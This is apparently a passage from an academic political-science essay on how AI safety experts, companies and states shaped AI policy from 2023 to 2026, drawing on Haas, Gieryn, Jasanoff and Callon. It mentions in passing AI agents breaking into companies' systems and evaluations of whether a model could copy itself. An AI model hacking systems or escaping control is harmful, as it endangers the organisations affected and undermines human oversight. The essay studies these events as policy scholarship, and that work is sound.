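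The influence of experts is also hard to separate from the influence of events. OpenAI and Anthropic reported the hacking incidents themselves, which means that company staff noticed them and managers decided to disclose them. Haas expected experts to set off some crises by publishing alarming findings. In 2026 the experts who disclosed the danger worked for the companies that had created it, so they were partly warning about their employers' own products.

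### The case for company influence

Companies had the most regular access to the government in this period. Officials met their leaders in April and September, and their representatives and trade groups in between. Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political action committee aligned with Trump. A sceptic could therefore say that officials listened to the people who built AI and funded campaigns, and that independent experts had little influence.

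Wei and colleagues provide the best framework for this argument. They define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. By this definition, a bad policy that industry did not influence is not capture, and neither is a good policy that industry successfully lobbied for. They asked congressional staff, academics, and experts from think tanks and other organisations in the United States and Europe which channels of industry influence mattered most. None of the interviewees then worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI.

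Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies can steer officials towards certain problems and solutions before anyone drafts a rule, for example by hosting workshops on which harms matter. Thirteen interviewees mentioned advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners. Ten mentioned influence on academic research, and nine mentioned control of information, since companies know much more about their models than officials do. Only four thought donations and gifts were important, though the interviews took place long before Brockman's contribution.

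Most interviewees who feared regulatory capture expected regulation that was too weak, or none at all. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, although this is the usual accusation in public debate. One interviewee mentioned limiting regulation to self-regulation, and another thought that companies' voluntary commitments in effect set the agenda for later rules. The accord fits both descriptions because it gives companies standards that they helped choose, which Congress may later treat as the starting point for a law.

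But companies already had an administration that opposed regulation, so lobbying alone does not explain why the White House wanted an accord. They may have supported one to discourage a stricter law after the hacking incidents, in which case their influence was also a response to those incidents. The companies also wanted different things. Amodei was the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing the development of the most advanced AI, whereas Sacks and his allies wanted as few rules as possible. Think tank analysts thought Sacks and his allies had won in June. The full title of CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* includes the claim that accelerationists "still rule the roost".

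The interviews also took place more than two years before the accord. They record which channels people thought mattered, so they cannot show whether any channel changed a decision. Most of the 17 interviewees did not believe that American AI policy had been captured at the time. They named 14 different goals for AI regulation, including innovation, fairness and the prevention of harm. People with different goals will disagree about whether a voluntary accord serves the public, so even strong evidence of company influence cannot settle whether the accord is a case of capture.

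Wei and colleagues' distinction between information and money suggests a way to tell company influence from expert influence. If officials adopted the accord because they accepted safety researchers' account of the danger, they should want outsiders to see the auditors' findings, since a company has reasons to play down bad results. If they adopted it mainly to suit the companies, they should be content to let the findings stay private. The deadlines agreed in December cover hiring auditors but not what the auditors must publish.

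### How Chinese experts founded a safety institute

Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the same Paris summit where Vance dismissed hand-wringing about safety. They described it as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. Singer and colleagues traced its origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents.

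A small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about catastrophic risk from AI in the late 2010s. The best-known people to raise this concern later included Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They worked alongside Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Yao told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Several members of this group signed international statements with Western researchers, and Yao and Xue wrote a paper on extreme AI risks with Bengio. By the 1992 definition, the group is plausibly a branch of an epistemic community that crosses borders, and the state already recognised its members' expertise.

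Their ideas entered official documents quite early, in 2021, when an advisory body that Xue chaired published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control. But the binding rules of the next two years dealt with recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and politically sensitive output, which the party saw as more immediate dangers. When officials finished their rules for generative AI in July 2023, they softened the draft and gave development as much weight as security, because they wanted economic growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns.

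The foreign institutes gave the group an opportunity. After Bletchley, some of the group's members wanted a Chinese body to join the same conversations. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese speakers welcomed the idea in response to remarks by the American physicist Max Tegmark. In July a major party meeting adopted the goal of an AI safety supervision system, though the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and an announcement took months.

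The association was a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry, which spared the government from choosing among them. As of June 2025 it did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget, while Britain's institute had more than 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year. It did not test models itself, although some of its members did. Its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development" and its Chinese name reverses the order, which Singer and colleagues think may reflect the priorities of its different audiences.

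Singer and colleagues conclude that the founders' concern was genuine, but that the government probably backed them mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions of AI. The experts received a platform but no authority over Chinese developers, whose success the leadership regarded as a source of growth, especially after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

There were some signs of wider influence. In December 2024, before the association's launch, seventeen Chinese AI companies signed domestic safety commitments, which an industry alliance under the ministry's guidance had modelled on an international set. The readout of a Politburo study session in April 2025 warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response systems. Singer and colleagues see the session as a sign that the group may be influencing China's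 leaders. The session might equally have been a reaction to DeepSeek's success, which made it more likely that a dangerous model would come from a Chinese company.

A disagreement over open models, which anyone can download, shows how national interests can divide experts with similar fears. Fu argued at the time of the launch that these models may be safer in some respects because outsiders can find their flaws. Bengio has warned that releasing ever more powerful models this way could lead to catastrophe. Chinese companies are among the leading developers of open models, so each position suits the industry on its side of the dispute. Both experts may be sincere, but they disagree along national lines, where shared expertise was supposed to produce agreement.

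The Chinese group also had excellent access to government long before it had an institution. Fu had been a senior diplomat, Xue advised the State Council, and President Xi Jinping had written to Yao to praise his scientific work. In the United States, people with looser ties to the government helped set up a body that tested companies' models. The difference in results probably depended less on the experts' standing than on what each government wanted from them. Washington wanted to examine its own companies' models in 2023, while Beijing wanted representatives abroad.

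### Great-power competition as an explanation

Kalish studied the same two countries and argues that rivalry between states kept the AI safety community from gaining lasting influence. In his account, the United States was receptive under Biden, but this gave way to political fragmentation, pressure to deregulate, and a return to using AI for strategic advantage. Chinese officials supported ethical principles and included experts in institutions, but prioritized ideological conformity and national security.

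The events of 2026 weaken the broad claim that competition with China is enough to keep safety off the agenda. The June order and the September accord happened even though the rivalry had not eased. In October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Biden also issued his 2023 order when his administration was already restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Because the rivalry was present throughout, it cannot by itself explain why policy changed in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

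A narrower version of the argument is still plausible, in which competition decides which parts of the safety agenda a government accepts. Preventing models from helping hackers protects American banks and agencies, so it fits a strategy of national strength. Slowing development and sharing safety research with China do not fit it, and neither became policy. This version also fits China, where the experts gained a role in diplomacy but little power over domestic companies. However, it is harder to refute, because almost any safety measure a government adopts can afterwards be described as serving its power.

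Kalish's explanation also overlaps with the one based on company influence. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that companies regularly tell policymakers to avoid regulating general-purpose AI so that the United States can win an arms race with China. If officials took the idea of a race from companies, then lobbying partly created what looks like pressure from international politics. Some of China's priorities may not come from rivalry, since the party would want to control what chatbots say about politics even if no other country had an AI industry.

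His case studies end in 2024, so they cover the rise of American interest but not its return after a collapse. He was writing about lasting influence, and the policies of 2026 are too new to count as lasting. A fair test would be whether the accord's auditors are still working after the next change of president.

### Belfield's forecast against the record

Belfield made his predictions in 2020, which makes them a better test of the theory than explanations written afterward. He judged how each of Cross's five conditions would develop over the next few years. Because he had studied the whole AI community, his forecasts apply only imperfectly to AI safety.

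| Condition | Belfield's forecast in 2020 | What followed in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain and prominent issue | AI would remain both, though the sense of crisis might fade | Correct on both, but ChatGPT and then Mythos renewed the sense of crisis |
| Access to decision-makers | High-level access would probably continue | Correct for company heads, but safety researchers lost allies in office in 2025 |
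| Good data and a fit with existing institutions | Data would probably improve | Correct for hacking ability, which officials now plan to measure, but less clear for loss of control |
| Early timing | The terms of debate would become more fixed, although jumps in AI's abilities could raise new problems | The terms changed twice, and the jumps mattered more than the hardening |
| Credibility and unity | Unclear whether the community would stay more united than its rivals | Members disagreed about regulation, and opponents such as Sacks had enough influence to stop an order |

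Belfield's forecast was mostly accurate, particularly its warning about jumps in capability, since Mythos made such a jump six years later. He also expected AI to become more political. He thought the community's window of influence might shrink but was unlikely to close, which was roughly right about the United States. Biden's order was revoked in 2025, but CAISI continued to test models and officials returned to the subject within about 15 months.

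He hedged most of these predictions and gave no probabilities, so it would have been hard for events to prove him badly wrong. For example, he predicted that access would "likely" continue and that debate might harden or reopen, which would fit several different outcomes.

The largest omission from Cross's framework was the 2024 election. Trump's inauguration did not change how uncertain the subject was, how good the data were or how united the experts were. The most important change was in who held office. The framework can record the result as a loss of access, but its conditions gave no way to predict that a new president would want different advice.

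Belfield's forecast also looks more accurate for the wider community than for its safety researchers, because the wider community includes people who work for AI companies. Amodei could reach the White House chief of staff while his company was suing the government, and few independent researchers had similar access. If company leaders count as members, the AI safety community's access looks almost continuous from 2023 to 2026, but if they don't, there is a sharp break in 2025 and the return of official interest in 2026 is harder to credit to the community.

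## How science and technology studies explains the same influence

Haas leaves it to the researcher to judge whether company heads such as Amodei belong to an epistemic community. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS) think the judgement itself needs explaining, and would ask how ministers, journalists and other scientists came to treat some people as experts on AI and ignore others. They see winning that standing as a large part of experts' influence, whereas Haas assumes experts have it before they influence anyone.

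Five STS concepts apply to AI safety. They differ in what they count as influence, in the evidence scholars collect for them, and in whether they treat ideas, people and institutions as separate.

| Idea | What influence consists of | Usual evidence | Keeps the three apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary work | Others accept a line between experts and non-experts | Speeches, popular writing, official reports | Mostly |
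| Epistemic cultures | Others take up a field's way of producing knowledge | Long observation in laboratories | Separates methods from beliefs, but not people from their organisation |
| Co-production | Knowledge and political order change together | Histories, comparisons between countries | No, on principle |
| Sociotechnical imaginaries | A vision of the future becomes part of how a state acts | Policy documents, speeches, comparisons between countries | Only partly, since a vision must take hold in institutions to count |
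| Actor-network theory | Someone gathers allies, including objects, until others depend on them | Step-by-step tracing of a controversy | No, on principle |

### Drawing the line around expertise

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied how scientists distinguish science from other activities when they want something from the public, which he called boundary work. Philosophers had long looked instead for the feature that makes science different from everything else. Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured in Victorian London and wanted more money and teaching posts for science. When Tyndall compared science with religion, he described it as practical and based on observed facts. When he compared it with engineering, which was producing steam engines and telegraphs with little apparent help from scientists, he described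 it as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake. He chose whichever description set science apart from the rival in question. Gieryn doesn't accuse him of bad faith, because both descriptions fit science.

Tyndall wanted to extend scientists' authority into areas that others controlled. Scientists also use boundary work to keep authority for themselves. In the early nineteenth century, anatomists in Edinburgh used it against phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. The anatomists insisted that only specialists could judge such claims, while the phrenologist George Combe told audiences to observe nature for themselves. Combe lost the dispute, and Edinburgh University refused him a chair. A third purpose of boundary work is to protect scientists' independence. In 1982 some American officials feared that the Soviet Union was building weapons with the help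 of American research. A National Academy of Sciences panel replied that university research was too basic to have helped much and should stay free of controls. The panel also argued that this research was essential to American technology and hinted that it deserved more money.

All three purposes appear in debates about AI. The 2023 statement on extinction listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and so claimed a place for AI researchers beside epidemiologists and defence officials. Academics who dismissed such work as fringe were guarding their own field. A company that asks for voluntary commitments on the grounds that only its own staff understand its models is protecting its independence, much as the panel did.

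The International AI Safety Report's rule against policy recommendations also draws a boundary between science and politics. STS Infrastructures, a research website, cites Sheila Jasanoff's 1990 work on how scientific advisers and regulatory agencies separate scientific tasks from political ones. The rule makes it easier for governments with opposed policies to support the same report, and it strengthens the writers' authority because they appear to have left politics to others. But the 2026 edition covers loss of control and omits bias and copyright, and that supposedly scientific choice affects what governments worry about.

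Gieryn shows more convincingly that scientists drew boundaries around science than that doing so had the effect they wanted. Tyndall advised the Board of Trade on lighthouses from 1866 to 1882, but officials followed the engineers' advice instead. British spending on civil research reached £2 million by 1914, two decades after his death, but many other things had changed by then. In his later book *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn argues that the authority of science is best explained by what happens after claims leave the laboratory for courtrooms, boardrooms and living rooms. For AI, the corresponding settings are hearings, consultations and summits.

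Powell and McKelvey (2024), in *AI policymaking as drama*, describe such occasions largely from their own experience as experts whom governments consulted. They treat policymaking as a play, with scenes that favour some actors over others. In the British scene of the mid-2010s, the subject was ethics, and companies issued principles and set up ethics boards. Discussion then moved to the technical auditing of models and, by 2023, to risk and safety. People whose expertise suited one scene could have no part in the next. One of the two worked on a project that raised the environmental harms of AI before these became a policy subject.

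They also describe the roles open to academics, including the paid consultant and the "good academic", who offers independent evidence. McKelvey tried the second role at a Canadian hearing on internet regulation, where he brought new measurements to show that a mobile provider was favouring certain applications. The chair asked why he had not submitted them earlier and would not promise to admit them, and the company rejected his claim.

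The third role they describe is the "policy operator", who uses public visibility to advance an agenda. Their example is Yoshua Bengio. Canada's government introduced an AI bill in 2022, but it attracted little notice until the next year, when Bengio signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI experiments. He then joined other leading Canadian researchers in a second letter urging Parliament to pass the bill quickly. The responsible minister, François-Philippe Champagne, cited the first letter to a parliamentary committee, along with more than 300 meetings and consultations. When a critic obtained the list, it showed mostly meetings with industry, held after the government had published the bill, and it included one of the two scholars.

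This is useful evidence that a government can collect experts to support a decision it has already made, as Dunlop also warned. It is less useful for measuring Bengio's influence, since the bill lapsed in January 2025 without becoming law. Powell and McKelvey's theatrical language leaves the changes of scene largely unexplained. They mention ChatGPT, technology money and new actors but do not weigh them against each other. They were also among those left out of the 2023 summit, so they noticed exclusions that the guests may have missed, and had reason to resent them.

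In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) calls AI safety a boundary object, something that different groups can share without agreeing on what it means. In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, safety included protection from discrimination. In SB 1047 it meant preventing mass casualties or enormous financial damage. Biden's 2023 order put civil rights, jobs and biosecurity under the same heading. If Wang is right, officials can cooperate on AI safety without the shared causal beliefs that Haas thinks experts must supply. But this vagueness is a disadvantage for the researchers, because a government can keep the word and change what it covers.

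### Adopting a way of working

Karin Knorr Cetina's *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) draws on her years of observing laboratory work among particle physicists at CERN and molecular biologists in Germany. The physicists worked in very large collaborations and put much of their effort into studying the errors of their own detectors. The biologists worked in small groups, and when a procedure failed they tended to try variations until one worked, often without finding out why the others had failed. An epistemic culture is the whole arrangement of equipment, habits and social organisation through which a field comes to know things, whereas the shared notions of validity in Haas's definition cover only the criteria by which members judge a claim.

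Ahmed and colleagues use Knorr Cetina's term in their paper's title, and the distinction matters for AI safety. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' experiment barely agreed on which proposals were better, so their shared criteria are weak. They may still share a way of working, in which people forecast, post drafts on forums and attack models to find their faults. A government that tests models before release has adopted part of that way of working. Someone who studies epistemic cultures would call this influence even if no official believed that an AI system could escape human control. Haas and Haas would probably call it mere adaptation.

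The testing programme that CAISI continued under Trump therefore counts as a success for the community on one view and as almost nothing on the other. Knorr Cetina's approach would require someone to spend months inside CAISI, because published results show little about how staff reach them. That observer might find that CAISI's testing routines came from ordinary software security, and the AI safety community would then deserve less credit than its presence there suggests.

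### Making the knowledge and the institution together

In *States of Knowledge* (2004), Jasanoff argues that the ways people know the world are inseparable from the ways they choose to live in it, an idea she calls co-production. Scholars who use the concept look for co-production in institutions, in people's identities as experts or citizens, and in the language and images that represent a problem. Litfin comes close to this idea in her account of the ozone talks, in which political pressure affected what experts treated as the important fact.

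The term "frontier model" is an example from AI. Biden's 2023 order triggered regulation when the computation used to train a model passed a threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was both a technical claim about where danger might begin and a rule about which companies the government would question. *The Stories We Govern By* criticises it for treating scale as a measure of danger. Trump's June 2026 order instead looks at a model's skill in cyberattacks and leaves the decision to the National Security Agency. The definition of a dangerous model changed along with the agency that decides which models meet it.

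A follower of Haas would ask who proposed each definition and whether officials accepted the reasons for it. A follower of Jasanoff would focus more on how each definition gave an agency something to govern and made one kind of expert necessary. Both could be right about the same document. Officials may also have chosen computation because companies already measure it, but neither researcher would discover this without looking for it.

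### Visions of the future

Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries in 2009, in a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented the state as the responsible regulator of a technology that might escape its makers' control and had to be contained. South Korean officials presented nuclear power as a means of national development. Jasanoff and Kim argue that these visions led the two countries to respond differently to later shocks, including the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. *The Stories We Govern By* adopts Jasanoff's later definition of imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures".

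*The Stories We Govern By* applies the idea to AI by reading one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established group that studies existential risk, represents the safety camp, the investor Marc Andreessen represents the accelerationists, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critical scholars. The paper compares the future each text expects, the social order it favours, the role it gives to science, and how much control it suggests people still have. MIRI wants a global "off switch" for superintelligence, Andreessen wants free markets, and DAIR wants affected communities to lead research and to be free to refuse harmful systems. The paper's main finding is that each text presents the future as nearly fixed unless people adopt that camp's own remedy.

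Manifestos are expected to sound like that, so the finding may reflect the genre more than the camps. MIRI is also much more pessimistic than many safety researchers, including most of those who work for AI companies. Jasanoff's definition requires a vision to take hold in institutions, which MIRI's off switch has not done. The paper does find similar assumptions in government policy, including Biden's computation threshold and the British institute's interest in loss of control. But it concedes that how such ideas reach policymakers is unclear, and it suggests interviews to find out. Without interviews, the evidence is a resemblance between texts, which is roughly where Haas's procedure would begin.

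Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, apply a related idea to more texts. They borrow the historian Reinhart Koselleck's notion of a mobilising concept, a word that people use to bring about the future it seems to describe. They chose 31 English-language texts on AI by prominent commentators, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release. Thirteen were by enthusiasts, ten by "catastrophists" and five by critics, and three presented several views. They read the texts closely for recurring themes, compared the claims with technical research, and asked what kind of politics each theme encouraged.

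Garibay-Petersen and colleagues found four themes: what humans are, who acts, how the economy should work, and how fast time is passing. Writers who say that AI threatens "humanity" make it harder to see that some groups will lose more than others. Writers who describe AI as out of control draw attention away from the people who build it. Writers who stress urgency leave little time for democratic debate and favour the experts already at hand. The researchers conclude that this kind of talk makes AI a political subject while discouraging political argument about it.

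Haas expects crises to send officials looking for advice. The point about urgency suggests that those who declare an emergency may also be presenting themselves as the people to solve it. But the sample contains mainly people who make such claims, so it cannot show whether officials or voters became less willing to argue. The fight over SB 1047, in which Hollywood unions and Nancy Pelosi took opposite sides, suggests that many were still willing.

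The paper's technical argument has held up poorly. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues thought that confident predictions of rapid progress often lacked a technical foundation, citing GPT-4's trouble with arithmetic and unfamiliar problems, and concluded that the predictions worked on a political level. By 2026 AI systems were completing software tasks that take a person hours, and AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The paper would have avoided this problem by following an older principle of the field. In the 1970s the sociologist David Bloor argued that scholars should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause, so that their explanations don't depend on guessing correctly which beliefs are true.

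### Gathering allies

Michel Callon and Bruno Latour were among the founders of actor-network theory in the 1980s. Callon's best-known study, from 1986, follows three marine biologists who wanted to restore the scallops of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany. They persuaded local fishermen and other scientists that each group could get what it wanted only if the biologists found out whether scallop larvae would attach to collectors, as larvae did in Japan. Callon calls this step making oneself an "obligatory passage point", and the reworking of other people's interests "translation". It worked at first, but then the larvae stopped attaching, fishermen raided the protected beds, and the biologists could no longer speak for either. Callon describes scallops and fishermen in the same terms to avoid deciding in advance whether nature or society caused the failure.

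Latour made a similar argument about Louis Pasteur. In his account, Pasteur's ideas about microbes spread through France because public health reformers, doctors and farmers took them up for their own purposes. Ideas gain strength this way and change as they spread. Haas describes a more orderly process, in which members of a community act partly as "cognitive baggage handlers" who bring ideas into institutions.

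The British decisions of 2023 suit this approach well. Sunak wanted an international role, the companies wanted to avoid legislation, and safety researchers wanted someone to test the models. A summit on frontier AI offered something to each. ARC Evals came close to being an obligatory passage point, because few others could tell the government whether a model might copy itself. The AI model Mythos led the White House to consider safety measures after years of argument had failed. An actor-network researcher would treat the model as a participant, while other accounts call it an outside event.

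The diplomatic and commercial motives that looked like alternatives to the community's influence thus become the means by which it had influence. This view is appealing because few ideas succeed without serving somebody's purpose. But it also prevents researchers from using those motives to argue that the community made little difference. Callon and Latour would not accept the division into ideas, people and institutions as a starting point, because they think the participants produce it.

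### Whether Haas takes authority for granted

Gieryn complained in 1983 that existing theories assumed the authority of science without explaining how science had acquired it. The same complaint applies to Haas, who treats experts' reputations as already established. Both quote a statement by the sociologists Barry Barnes and David Edge that science in modern societies "is near to being the source of cognitive authority", but Gieryn quotes it while describing disputes that scientists had to win, and Haas quotes it to explain why officials defer to them.

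He does offer a history of that deference. Governments around the world had about 850 ministries in 1950 and 2,500 by 1975, and the US government nearly doubled its scientific and technical staff between 1954 and 1983. States took on more technical work, hired professionals to do it and came to rely on them. This explains why officials listen to scientists in general, but not why they listen to one group of scientists over another.

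Haas adopts what he calls a limited constructivist view, in which the world exists independently of observers but people create the categories they use to describe it. One heading in his 1992 article reads "Reality is socially constructed." The objection is therefore mistaken if it assumes he believes in neutral experts who report the facts. He thinks experts can still reach agreement about the world in the long run, and that their descriptions may become more accurate as they do. Until then, he writes, knowledge is "only accepted belief, not correct belief". He also infers that whoever describes reality for everyone else has great social and political power, a conclusion that most STS scholars would accept.

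Haas also considers the charge that expert advice merely disguises deeper economic or social forces. He grants that social conditions affect all technical advice, but denies that they affect every discipline equally or permanently. His examples include atmospheric scientists who stood by their findings on ozone against the immediate interests of the companies they worked for, and C. Everett Koop, the US surgeon general, who personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds. To check for hidden influences, Haas recommends reading histories of the disciplines from which a community takes its ideas.

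These examples show that experts can resist pressure, which is a fair answer to the charge of disguise, but they don't show where the experts' authority came from. Koop separated his medical judgement from his moral one, and people could trust his medical judgement partly because he did. Haas sees integrity in this, and Gieryn would also see a boundary that protected the standing of medicine. The two readings are compatible, but only Gieryn's helps explain why the public listened to a doctor on that subject.

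This gap matters more for AI safety than it did for ozone. By the 1980s atmospheric chemistry was an established science, and few people doubted that chemists were the right people to ask about chlorine. Bengio shared his Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, who also warns of catastrophe, and Yann LeCun, who rejects the warning, so the prize cannot explain why Sunak's government took up one side's concerns. It is also not obvious that skill in building AI makes anyone an expert on how societies collapse. Much of what needs explaining in AI safety is scientists' influence beyond their training. Haas cites the physicist Alvin Weinberg's argument that such influence is common, but he does not build it into his mechanism.

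### Whether accounts of mutual shaping can be wrong

Co-production has its own problem, since almost any sequence of events fits it. A scholar can say that experts' ideas shaped an agency or that the agency shaped their ideas, depending on which came first. Britain's turn to AI safety and the American institute's move away from the word "safety" are both easy to describe as co-production. Actor-network theory has a similar weakness. Its users can explain a project's success by listing the allies who stayed, or its failure by listing those who deserted, but they usually know the result before they begin.

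Jasanoff partly accepts this. She presents co-production as an idiom for interpreting complicated events and does not claim that it has the predictive power of a theory. That defence is reasonable, but a scholar who relies on it cannot also claim that co-production explains the Bletchley summit better than Haas's theory does, because the two are no longer rival explanations of the same thing.

Boundary work and imaginaries can yield testable predictions. Gieryn's argument implies that scientists will change their description of science when their audience or rival changes. A researcher could compare what an AI company tells legislators considering subsidies with what it tells those considering licences. If it describes its models the same way to both, boundary work explains little. Jasanoff and Kim's argument implies that governments with different visions will respond differently to the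 same shock. A researcher could record each government's vision now and see whether it predicts the response to the next model as alarming as Mythos.

Haas's account also involves mutual shaping. He writes that ideas "would be sterile without carriers", and that the influence of a community and of its ideas may reinforce each other. But his research procedure can produce evidence against his account. If it shows that officials held the belief before any expert reached them, the community did not supply it. Scholars of mutual shaping seldom name a finding that would count against their account.

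## Whether the contributions of ideas, people and institutions can be separated

Haas's procedure can show that experts did not supply a belief if officials already held it. People who argue about AI safety's influence usually want to know, more specifically, whether a government acted because of the argument, who made it, or the posts those people held. Whether these causes can be separated depends on what "separate" means, and people use the word in three ways.

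Separating ideas, people and institutions can mean describing each on its own. A historian of Britain's AI Safety Institute could list the founding beliefs, the researchers who held them, and the taskforce, budget and advisory board through which they worked. This takes clear definitions and some care, since an adviser belongs on the list of people and her advisory post on the list of institutions.

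Separating the contributions can also mean working out their order in time. A historian would ask whether ministers accepted the researchers' beliefs before or after giving them jobs, and letters, minutes and dates of appointment can often show which came first.

In the most ambitious sense, separating the contributions means giving each channel a share of the result, such as attributing half of the institute's work to the argument and a quarter to the staff. Most disputes about AI safety's influence are about these shares, even when the evidence is a description or a sequence of events. Politico found fellows working in congressional offices, but a list of fellows cannot show how much of a policy they caused.

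### How far Haas's framework gets

The 1992 definition of an epistemic community leaves out access to government, so researchers who use it can separate experts from the posts they hold. Separating experts from their ideas is harder. Members of an epistemic community share certain beliefs by definition, so researchers cannot study the community apart from those beliefs. The framework therefore separates like-minded experts from their posts, while the debate about AI safety separates ideas, people and institutions.

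The framework only partly establishes the order in which ideas, people and institutions contribute. Uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalization form a sequence, but the 1992 article leaves unclear whether experts need posts before they can persuade anyone. Haas has a more limited aim when it comes to each one's share of the influence. He wants to find out how far a community's views shaped the content of a policy and how far other actors and political forces did. That would divide the credit between the community and everyone else, but not between its members and their ideas.

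### The case that the channels come as a package

The article gives reasons for not attempting that second division. The best known is that ideas "would be sterile without carriers". The remark follows a passage on why ideas matter to policy, with examples such as the free-trade thinking that helped to overcome farmers' resistance to repealing Britain's tariffs on grain. Haas admits that such examples don't explain how ideas spread, why some prevail, or whether social conditions produce ideas or only affect which ones people accept. Until scholars can answer these questions, he thinks, it is hard to maintain that ideas are causes in their own right and not just links through which other causes work. Carriers are his answer to how ideas spread.

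The claim that ideas need carriers is true but trivial if anyone who holds an idea counts as a carrier, since an idea that nobody holds cannot affect anything. If only recognised experts count, the claim is sometimes false. A page earlier, Haas himself quotes John Maynard Keynes's remark that practical men are usually "the slave of some defunct economist", which implies that an expert's ideas can influence people who have no contact with the expert. An aide who has read *Superintelligence* could likewise repeat its argument without meeting a safety researcher. Dunlop cites the political scientist Claudio Radaelli's description of Haas's view of knowledge as "anthropomorphic", because it puts the experts who create knowledge at the centre of the analysis. Haas is right that ideas need someone to carry them, but different people can carry the same idea, and a researcher can compare them.

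Haas also argues that one cannot reduce a community to its ideas, because members pass on a policy idea together with their other beliefs and a political vision. A researcher who recommends testing AI models before release may convey as well that the stakes are enormous and that companies should not check themselves. An official who accepts the recommendation may adopt those beliefs too. Haas sees members as gatekeepers who influence which new ideas enter institutions.

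It is hard to know whether a community's ideas, people or institutions changed an official's mind. But Haas's definition lists these parts separately, and Dunlop points out that he divides a community's beliefs into four kinds, then treats what experts pass on as "a unified good". Officials can accept one part and reject another. A government might accept that AI models need testing without accepting that human extinction is at stake. And if a community adds something beyond its ideas, two groups that recommend the same policy could have different effects. Safety researchers and AI ethics researchers have both asked for outside checks on AI companies, for different reasons. If officials listened to only one group, that would suggest that a recommendation's influence depends partly on who makes it.

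Haas's third reason is that a community's influence and its ideas "may well be mutually reinforcing". Suppose an adviser predicts that the next AI model will be able to break into banks, and it does. Officials trust her next warning more and invite her to more meetings, where more of them hear her ideas. As this repeats, her standing and support for her ideas both grow, and an observer cannot tell from that alone which caused the other to grow.

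Institutions can also shape a community's ideas. Dunlop cites Adler and Haas's expectation that a community may add new ideas to its core beliefs as its bureaucratic influence grows. If safety researchers came to treat cyberattacks as the main danger because agencies paid them to test for cyberattacks, the agencies would have helped create an idea they later seemed to learn from the researchers.

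This is the best of the three reasons, because a simple before-and-after comparison would not work if there were such a loop. However, Haas says only that the reinforcement may occur, and even in a loop, events happen in some order. A researcher who can show that the prediction came before the invitations has separated the channels in time, whether or not she can say how much each contributed. Proponents of co-production would object that the expert and the agency were never separate, but Haas does not go that far.

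A few pages later he writes that the organisational structures through which knowledge spreads "may be equally important", and cites studies of pesticides in which governments with the same expert evidence responded differently. Those studies are good evidence that agreed knowledge is not enough, but they do not show that institutions matter as much as knowledge, which would require a way of comparing the two.

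### Passages that pull the channels apart

Other parts of the same article depend on separating the community as a whole from everything else. Haas advises researchers to use counterfactuals and to compare countries where a community was active with countries where it was not. Both methods assume that one can imagine the policy process without the community.

Haas goes further in discussing the sociologist Diana Crane's 1981 work on international scientific and professional associations. Political scientists had already mapped the informal channels between officials and experts in different countries, but had not been able to show that these channels independently affected outcomes. According to Haas, Crane found that experts' shared causal beliefs were more important than the channels they used. This ranking is a rough claim about how much each factor contributed. It fits awkwardly with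 his suggestion, three pages earlier, that organisational structures may be equally important.

The passage he quotes from Crane supports a slightly different conclusion. She writes that political influence may come from an expert committee, which need not belong to any association, and that an "invisible college" of experts cuts across the organisations involved. This is evidence that informal networks of people matter more than formal bodies. It does not separate the influence of the experts from that of their beliefs, because the members of an invisible college bring both. Crane's finding therefore separates people and ideas from institutions, as the 1992 definition does.

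Adler and Haas separate the contributions by time, with ideas mattering most at the start, people while the ideas spread, and institutions afterwards. Their *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* describes communities as sources of new policies, as channels that spread the policies between countries, and as catalysts when governments choose among them. It adds that a community's influence persists "mainly through the institutions that they help create". *Policy Knowledge Epistemic Communities*, an encyclopedia entry by Haas (2001), similarly attributes the international spread of ideas to members' ability to persuade others, gain bureaucratic influence and keep it over time.

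That is a useful hypothesis, but to justify the word "mainly", researchers would need to count how often ideas survive through an agency and how often they survive without one. Britain's institute kept researching loss of control after the government renamed it, which fits the claim. Other ideas might last without an agency. Dunlop notes that a community's ideas may still influence policy long after its members have left politics, perhaps because officials learned them in training or because nobody has proposed an alternative.

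### How three contributions can add up to 300 percent

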